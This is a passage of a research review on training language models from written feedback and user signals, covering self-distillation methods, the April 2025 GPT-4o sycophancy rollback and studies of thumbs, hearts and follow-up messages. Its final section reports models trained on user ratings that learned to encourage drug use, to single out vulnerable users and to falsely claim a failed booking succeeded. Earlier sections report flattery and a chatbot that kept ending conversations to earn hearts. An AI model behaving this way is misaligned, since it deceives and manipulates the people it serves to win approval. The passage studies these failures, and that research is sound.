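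A model can also learn from preferences in its prompt without changing its weights. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, trained a network on many tasks, each with comparisons between actions or between whole attempts. The network adapted immediately to a new task when given at most three recorded attempts with comparisons. When the comparisons covered single actions, the training loss resembled DPO's, except that the policy also received the comparisons as input. On a simulated robot arm, this version outperformed a method trained on true rewards and examples of the best actions.

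The paper calls its approach reward-free, meaning that the network never receives the true reward. When the comparisons covered whole attempts, the team still trained a network to estimate a reward for every action. All the preferences came from a program that used the Bradley-Terry model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* has a similar design but makes the reward central, using a transformer to infer a person's reward parameters from a few of their choices in the prompt. A model can therefore adapt to a person from their prompt with or without a reward.

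### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Moving a student towards a better teacher sounds safe, but Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that an SDPO-style update can lower the student's average reward. Their example has an excellent, a mediocre and a bad option. The table adds illustrative numbers, with one idealised update at a learning rate of 0.1:

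| Reply | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | After an SDPO-style update | After a forward update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average reward | | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The self-teacher is better than the student on average, but it rarely gives the mediocre reply. The SDPO-style update multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the student's, raised to the power 0.1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes the mediocre reply less likely and shifts more of its lost probability to the bad reply than to the excellent one.

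SDPO's loss uses *reverse* KL divergence, which weights disagreements by the student's probabilities, whereas Agrawal and colleagues minimise *forward* cross-entropy, which weights them by the teacher's. With forward cross-entropy and a small enough step, the student's reward rises in proportion to the teacher's lead, as in the last column. In this simple example, repeated SDPO-style updates towards a fixed teacher would also eventually reach 0.63. But SDPO's self-teacher usually changes during training, and its feedback differs from one answer to the next, so the student may not recover from a drop in reward.

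SDPO also updates each token using only the disagreement at that token. If an opening sentence causes a problem three paragraphs later, the later disagreement doesn't count toward the update for the opening. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which this shortcut leads to an average reward of 1/3, while the full calculation reaches 2/5. Their method, DistIL, includes the later disagreements and uses the forward loss. It beat SDPO and GRPO on science, programming and mathematics. With longer training, SDPO became less stable, and its results on biology questions fell sharply after about 100 steps. DistIL can also learn from a teacher's written answers without access to the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher could be a person.

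### Information the student will not have

The self-teacher's extra information can leak into the student's behaviour. When the tenant's complaint is in its prompt, the self-teacher may favour a sentence about her deadline, and training can teach the student to write such sentences to tenants who have no deadline. The reverse KL loss offers some protection because it gives little weight to phrases the student almost never writes. If the student gives the first word of such a phrase a probability of 0.001 and the self-teacher gives it 0.2, the forward loss pushes that word up dozens of times harder than the reverse loss does. Using the forward loss to fix the problem in the table could therefore make leakage worse.

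The student may also learn to sound as confident as the self-teacher without learning what the self-teacher knows. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation can make a model express less uncertainty as it reasons, and warns that this may produce more confident wrong answers. A self-teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need to write "wait, let me check that", but the student may need to check because it doesn't have the solution.

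SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, but this may be less of an advantage than it seems. On one chemistry question, GRPO's model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while SDPO's got it right in 764. Hübotter and colleagues regard the extra words as filler. However, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on 800 of their own chains of reasoning, all with correct answers and no expressions of doubt. Accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

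The competition has only 30 questions, so the larger drop is from five correct answers to one. Still, both models got worse after training on only correct solutions. Brevity probably does less harm on multiple-choice science questions, where SDPO's accuracy usually rose, than on long problems where a model has to correct its own mistakes.

### Feedback the self-teacher cannot use

All of these methods assume that the model understands the feedback. In October, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, tested this on agents that handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. The feedback was whatever the tools returned, such as the new state of an order. This tells the agent what happened but not what it should have done. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts succeeded:

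| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| SDPO with tool outputs | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| SDPO with tool outputs and correct outcomes | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| GRPO with scores | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| SELF with tool outputs | 38.7% | 43.2% |

SDPO helped a little when the self-teacher saw only the tool outputs. When it also saw the correct outcome and whether the attempt had succeeded, training made the agent worse. Guo and colleagues conclude only that extra information doesn't necessarily help. Leakage is one possible explanation, because the agent can't act on an outcome it hasn't seen.

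Their own method, SELF, adds a second exercise in which the model predicts what the tools will return after each action. Without this exercise, the smaller model's self-teacher succeeded 30.1% of the time and its student 29.4%, so the student had almost nothing to learn from it. With the exercise, the figures were 46.7% and 38.7%. The self-teacher with the highest success rate, 49.1%, had a student that reached only 36.5%, so making the self-teacher as strong as possible isn't the right aim.

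Predicting feedback seems to work only alongside training on the task itself. When Guo and colleagues removed the self-distillation, the smaller model's success rate fell to 20.1%, below its untrained level. Luo and colleagues had earlier trained a model only to write critiques of given answers, and its average on the five mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

The self-teacher can also understand a critique correctly and be wrong to follow it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to obey them indiscriminately. For example, a tenant might insist that she doesn't need her landlord's consent because her brother never needed his landlord's. A self-teacher that defers to her would train the student to give wrong legal advice. A conventional reward model is partly protected from this because it averages over many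 raters.

### Learning a new task and keeping old skills

Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO preserved unrelated skills slightly better than GRPO did. Guo and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments, SDPO lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 34.4% to 31.0%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged. Such conflicts are common in this literature. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, September 2026) attributes many of them to design choices that each group had fixed differently.

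They did 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks, mostly with a demonstration in the self-teacher's prompt. They varied whether the student or the self-teacher generated the practice answers, how quickly the self-teacher followed the student, and whether the loss used forward or reverse KL divergence. Two of the tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. In one, all arithmetic was in base nine, with no mention of this in the questions.

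On the contradictory tasks, training on the self-teacher's answers added a median of 8 percentage points to what the student learned, with almost no extra forgetting. A student that trains on its own answers keeps working in base ten, so it seldom reaches the situations where it needs the new rule. On the other tasks, it made little difference who wrote the answers. The advice to train a model on its own output therefore suits correcting habits better than teaching something the model would never produce on its own.

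The student usually learned more from a self-teacher that followed it slowly than from a frozen one, because the moving teacher improved as the student did. If the teacher followed too quickly, it picked up the student's errors and taught them back to the student. At the fastest rate, Qwen2.5-7B ended at or below its untrained accuracy on every task. The best rate depended on the task and the model, which may explain why some studies had recommended a moving self-teacher and others a frozen one. The direction of the KL divergence mattered less overall. Forward KL caused some loss of general ability in Qwen but none in Ministral, the other model.

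Ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations taught the new task best in most cases, but the models lost between 3 and 21 points on general tests. Most self-distillation settings forgot less than fine-tuning did for the same amount learned. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported that their method consistently beat fine-tuning. Zuin and colleagues agree that it balances learning and forgetting better, but not that it teaches the new task better. A developer who only needs a model for base-nine arithmetic may still prefer fine-tuning.

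### Putting written feedback into a learned reward

Developers can combine written feedback with a reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use written feedback to improve a learned grader, then train the policy on the grader's scores. When the policy begins to over-optimise the grader, they collect new feedback on the policy's latest output, update the grader, and resume training. They wanted to save experts' time in fields where no program can check the answer.

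In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and the larger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The grader and the policy started as the same model. Ye and Benton measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements.

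| Task | How the grader learned from the expert | Share of possible improvement | Reduction in expert judgements |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stories | It didn't | 8% | – |
| Stories | Scoring guide in its prompt | up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Stories | Fine-tuning | about 80% | up to 20-fold |
| Stories | Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100% | 3-fold |
| Experiment plans | It didn't | 39% | – |
| Experiment plans | Scoring guide in its prompt | about 35% | 30-fold |
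| Experiment plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

Putting the expert's advice in the grader's prompt took little effort but was not very effective. For the experiment plans, it did no better than the grader's own judgement, so the 30-fold saving means little there. Fine-tuning worked much better, but in the story experiment it needed at least about 3,000 expert judgements to begin with, because the first rounds tended to make the grader agree less with the expert.

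The expert's written reasons made the reward harder to exploit. Ye and Benton trained another grader on the same number of expert judgements but kept only the numerical scores. The policy over-optimised this grader within 200 steps of every update, while the grader trained on the full written judgements resisted over-optimisation much better. The faithfulness objection to scores therefore applies more to discarding the expert's reasons than to using a reward.

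Ye and Benton also trained the grader with a form of self-distillation. The grader wrote an assessment of a story with the expert's comments in its prompt, then learned to produce that assessment without the comments. To limit leakage, they discarded any assessment that mentioned the comments. The training worked equally well whether or not the grader saw the expert's score, so an expert could write only comments and let the grader assign the scores.

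These savings are in a language model's time, not a person's. Real experts may be less consistent than Claude and write shorter comments. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. SDPO's feedback came from programs and the model's own attempts, and Luo and colleagues' feedback came from GPT-5-nano, so those results don't show how much human effort written feedback saves either.

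## Learning from users: the GPT-4o reward change and training on conversations

Chatbot users give feedback when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, copy an answer, rephrase a request, complain, or leave. This feedback costs a developer far less than paid ratings and comes from the people the system serves. But users see only part of what the system does, and most never comment on it. Some developers add these signals to a reward as one more term, while a newer method trains the model directly on users' replies.

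### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's training method resembled InstructGPT's, but the company scored each response with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The weight on each signal affected how the model behaved.

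The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and in some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

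OpenAI didn't say how it weighted the signals, but a hypothetical example shows how adding one can reverse a ranking. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the candid reply leads by 0.12. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.06, and training makes flattery more common even though the primary signal still scores the candid reply higher.

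Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for deployment measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

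### Signal, weights or testing

The fault could lie in the thumbs data, in how OpenAI combined it with other signals, or in the tests. An experiment at Meta helps separate these explanations because it varied the weight on a user signal and kept the others fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would put a heart on a message, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with different weights on this reward and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

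| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason and said "bye" at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on hearts therefore introduced the bias, and a lower weight reduced the damage without removing it.

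The version that kept saying goodbye received the most hearts from real users, so choosing by that test would have meant picking the worst version. The drop in quality showed up only in a separate helpfulness score and when people read the conversations. OpenAI's user tests had a similar weakness. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same approval that training had just increased.

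The failure to test for sycophancy seems to have been the most avoidable fault. Any signal from users will have some bias, and a developer can't know in advance how much weight to give it. But OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it could have measured sycophancy without relying on users' approval. It has since said that it will add such tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

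Hearts contain real information. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users later gave hearts. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to use the chatbot in their second week, though people can keep using a product that flatters them.

### Training on the user's next message

Unlike a thumbs-down, a user's next message often shows what was wrong with a response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) adapts SDPO, the self-distillation method for learning from written feedback, to use whatever the user writes next, without anyone having to label it.

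In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the assistant to answer YES or NO. The assistant replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The self-teacher then re-scores the first answer as before, with a prompt that includes the objection and an instruction to use it as a guide. "YES" still fits, but with the objection in the prompt, the model would probably stop there. The comma after "YES" therefore gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

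These experiments assigned credit or blame only to the tokens in the logged answer. On average, this gives the same update as comparing every possible next token if the model being trained wrote the answer itself. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote these answers, because the conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the update.

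They used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat with about 20,000 conversations. Some 6,000 had no second message from the user. The other 14,000 provided about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The table shows each model's score before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
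|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to reference answers, and IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B improved the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on Arena-Hard's difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

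Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers alone lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, probably because the answers came from older models and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The answers became useful when training also included how users had reacted to them.

However, the 14,000 conversations came from WildFeedback, which keeps only about 3% of WildChat, chosen because users express dissatisfaction or ask for corrections. Training Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.7 and its IFEval score to 84.5, about half the earlier gains, and lowered its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The method doesn't need labels on individual messages, but it works better if someone first finds the conversations that contain feedback.

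The experiments also included no reward model trained on the same conversations, so they don't show which approach gets more out of the data.

#### Adapting to one person

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether SDPO could adapt a model to one person. They had Qwen3-4B summarise Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual explanations for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. Giving the original model a written description of the user's taste worked about as well.

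When the simulated user reversed its preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, from 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. One simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question."

These simulated users gave much better feedback than real ones do. The simulator was instructed to comment on every answer and to consider only the user's stated preferences, and the judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness. The results show that the model can quickly learn what style a user prefers, but they can't show whether it would also learn to tell that user comforting falsehoods.

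#### Replies about something else

Users often move on to another topic. In one of the team's examples, the assistant drafts an email and the user then asks, "What is 27*4?" The question gives no information about the quality of the email, and the advantages of the email's tokens were close to zero. The team saw the same pattern in their other examples of unrelated replies, although some tokens had slightly positive advantages. They suggest that the model often treats a change of subject as neutral or as weak evidence that its last answer was good. That is a reasonable guess about most users, but some change the subject because they have given up.

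### Does the method maximise a hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer an idealised proof that SDPO increases the user's hidden reward, though nobody estimates that reward. For a conversation $x$, an answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$, they make two assumptions:

$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)},\qquad \pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$$

The left-hand formula describes a user who tends to send messages that lead to more reward. The right-hand one says that a model that has seen the message updates its answer by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the messages the user might send, the advantage of the whole answer is then

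$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the hidden reward and $Z$ is the normalising term for the user's choice of message.

The proof supports less than it seems to because the normalising term here depends on both the prompt and the answer, so it can offset the difference in reward between two answers. In DPO, the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared.

The Bayesian assumption also doesn't match how the method works. Bayes' rule is a way to infer which answer probably came before the user's message. Suppose "YES, water is wet" draws the objection 60% of the time and a bare "YES" draws it 1% of the time, and the model was equally likely to write either. After seeing the objection, a Bayesian would give the wordy answer a probability of 0.98, and training would reinforce the answer the user disliked. The actual model makes the wordy answer less likely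 because it is prompted to use the message as guidance. The method therefore depends on the model following that instruction sensibly. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions highly stylised, and their experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

SDPO needs a model that already understands what the user's message means. Clicks and gestures don't come with a known meaning, so a system may have to learn which signals indicate satisfaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) studies a learner that sees a situation, acts, and then receives feedback but never the reward. The learner trains a decoder to estimate the reward from the feedback while training a policy to maximise those estimates.

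Without further assumptions, the decoder might, for example, treat long messages as approval, and the policy might then learn to confuse people so that they write long messages. The original method therefore assumes that feedback depends only on the hidden reward. Once you know whether a person is satisfied, knowing the situation or the system's action doesn't help you predict their feedback. Under this assumption, the decoder's mistakes don't favour one policy over another.

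A nod might roughly meet this condition, but a written reply doesn't, because someone satisfied with an answer about a lease writes different words from someone satisfied with a recipe. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback depend on the action too, but not on the situation. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) trains the decoder with an objective designed to enforce the original condition and reports better results than earlier algorithms, but this objective doesn't change whether people's feedback meets the condition.

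#### What silence means

In chat logs, users most often give no visible response to an answer, so a developer who treats every uncopied answer as bad will penalize many good ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this with ImplicitRM, a method they present in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to act. Users who don't copy fall into three groups: satisfied people who weren't inclined to act, dissatisfied people who would have copied a good answer, and dissatisfied people who wouldn't have copied any answer.

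If $p$ is the chance that the user is satisfied and $t$ the chance that they are inclined to act, then

$$\Pr(\text{satisfied}\mid\text{no copy})=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7. For a factual question whose answer people usually save, $t$ might be 0.9, and silence lowers the chance that the user was satisfied to 0.19. In casual conversation, $t$ might be 0.2, and silence lowers that chance only to 0.65. ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$. It uses their current estimates to divide the silent users among the three groups, retrains both networks on the result, and repeats.

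Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased reward model if the estimated group probabilities are correct. That is a large assumption, because a log records only how often people copy an answer, which is $p$ times $t$. If 14% of users copy it, perhaps 70% liked it and 20% of those copied it, or 20% liked it and 70% of those did. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases without a further assumption about how satisfaction and the inclination to act vary between answers.

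The tests also used simulated users. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and hid many of the positive ones, as if those users had liked the response but not acted on it. The chance of acting depended on the true preference. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% when silence counted as disapproval and 48% for the best rival method. Its lead over counting silence as disapproval was largest when few satisfied users acted, as is usual in practice. The method still counts every copy as approval, although people also copy wrong answers to correct them or to show a friend.

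### Both routes on real conversations

Real messages are ambiguous even to careful readers, so how much feedback a developer finds in them depends partly on what the developer counts as feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied broader categories to messages from the same source, and its figures imply that about 36% of follow-up messages were new attempts containing some feedback.

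Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 answers labelled by users' reactions, with no comparisons from paid raters. Their 8B model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test designed to detect reward models that favour style over substance, while the conventional reward models they tested scored at most 62.8%. Their model scored lower than most of those models on the more general RewardBench.

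Users also often complained when the assistant rightly refused a request, so the reward model learned from their labels to give refusals low scores. Correcting just 572 labels raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on cases where the assistant should refuse, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on cases where the assistant should help. Such a large effect from so few labels is worrying, but having a separate reward model made the effect easy to measure before any policy was trained on that model. SDPO could learn from the same complaints, and the benchmarks that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported didn't test whether the model still refused when it should.

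Jin and colleagues compared a fairly direct method with a reward-based one. In the first, a model rewrote each unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the rewrite. In the second, a reward model ranked 64 new answers to each request, taking into account a written profile of the user based on earlier conversations. The table gives win rates according to judge models, with each user's history taken into account in the personal test:

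| Training | Personal test | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward with a user profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |
| Reward without a profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |

The two methods did about equally well for individual users, but the reward-based one did much better on general requests. Most of that lead came from a reward model that somebody else had already trained, since the reward-based method did almost as well without the users' profiles.

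The rewriting method was also only partly direct, since Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor rewrites and low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gains shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the personal test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the general ones. Using the words of a reply avoids reducing it to a score, but a person or model still has to decide which replies to follow.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also found that the content of a complaint can mislead. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on the short questions of MT-Bench when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints, up from 6.38 when it had not. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests,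 Vicuna-7B's score instead fell from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it scored before fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which makes its answers worse when the request already says exactly what the user wants. Training on the tenant's complaint about her lease could likewise worsen the answers given to someone who had asked for a full explanation.

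Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for complying with improper requests.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Before the GPT-4o incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a model might go to please its users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a direct method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, without paired answers or a separate reward model.

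Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted it to. It also learned to say that a flight booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when they didn't hear about it. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

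The remedies only partly worked. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the failed booking but began talking users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which had barely detected the harmful behaviour before.

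These were small models by today's standards, though the same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe some of their scenarios as unrealistic. The general concern became more credible when real users later rewarded flattery from GPT-4o and farewells from Meta's chatbot, but neither model singled out vulnerable people in those cases.

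Williams and colleagues blame the feedback rather than KTO, and they got similar results in preliminary tests with a different training method. Removing the reward model therefore does not protect against the problem when people approve of the wrong things.

SDPO might do somewhat better, because the self-teacher reads the user's message and may recognise a bad request. But it can't correct for what the user doesn't know. If the assistant falsely reports a successful booking and the user replies "Great, thanks", the message contains no evidence of the lie. The user may later say that the airline has no record of the booking, but SDPO applies each message only to the answer just before it.

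*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) addresses a related problem in agents by summarising what happened later as feedback on each earlier step. In its example, an agent invents a customer's details and the database returns only a message that no such user was found. With the summary, training focuses on the point where the agent made up the details. The method matched or beat GRPO with an eighth as many practice attempts, but it can help only if the deception is discovered before training.

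Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to corrupt the model, and they didn't test it on users who reward flattery or lies. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that interprets the user's message, so that the self-teacher could accept a request for shorter answers but ignore a demand for agreement. That seems worth trying, but it would probably need testing for subtler manipulation as well as obvious harm, given that the booking assistant switched from lying to discouraging travel.
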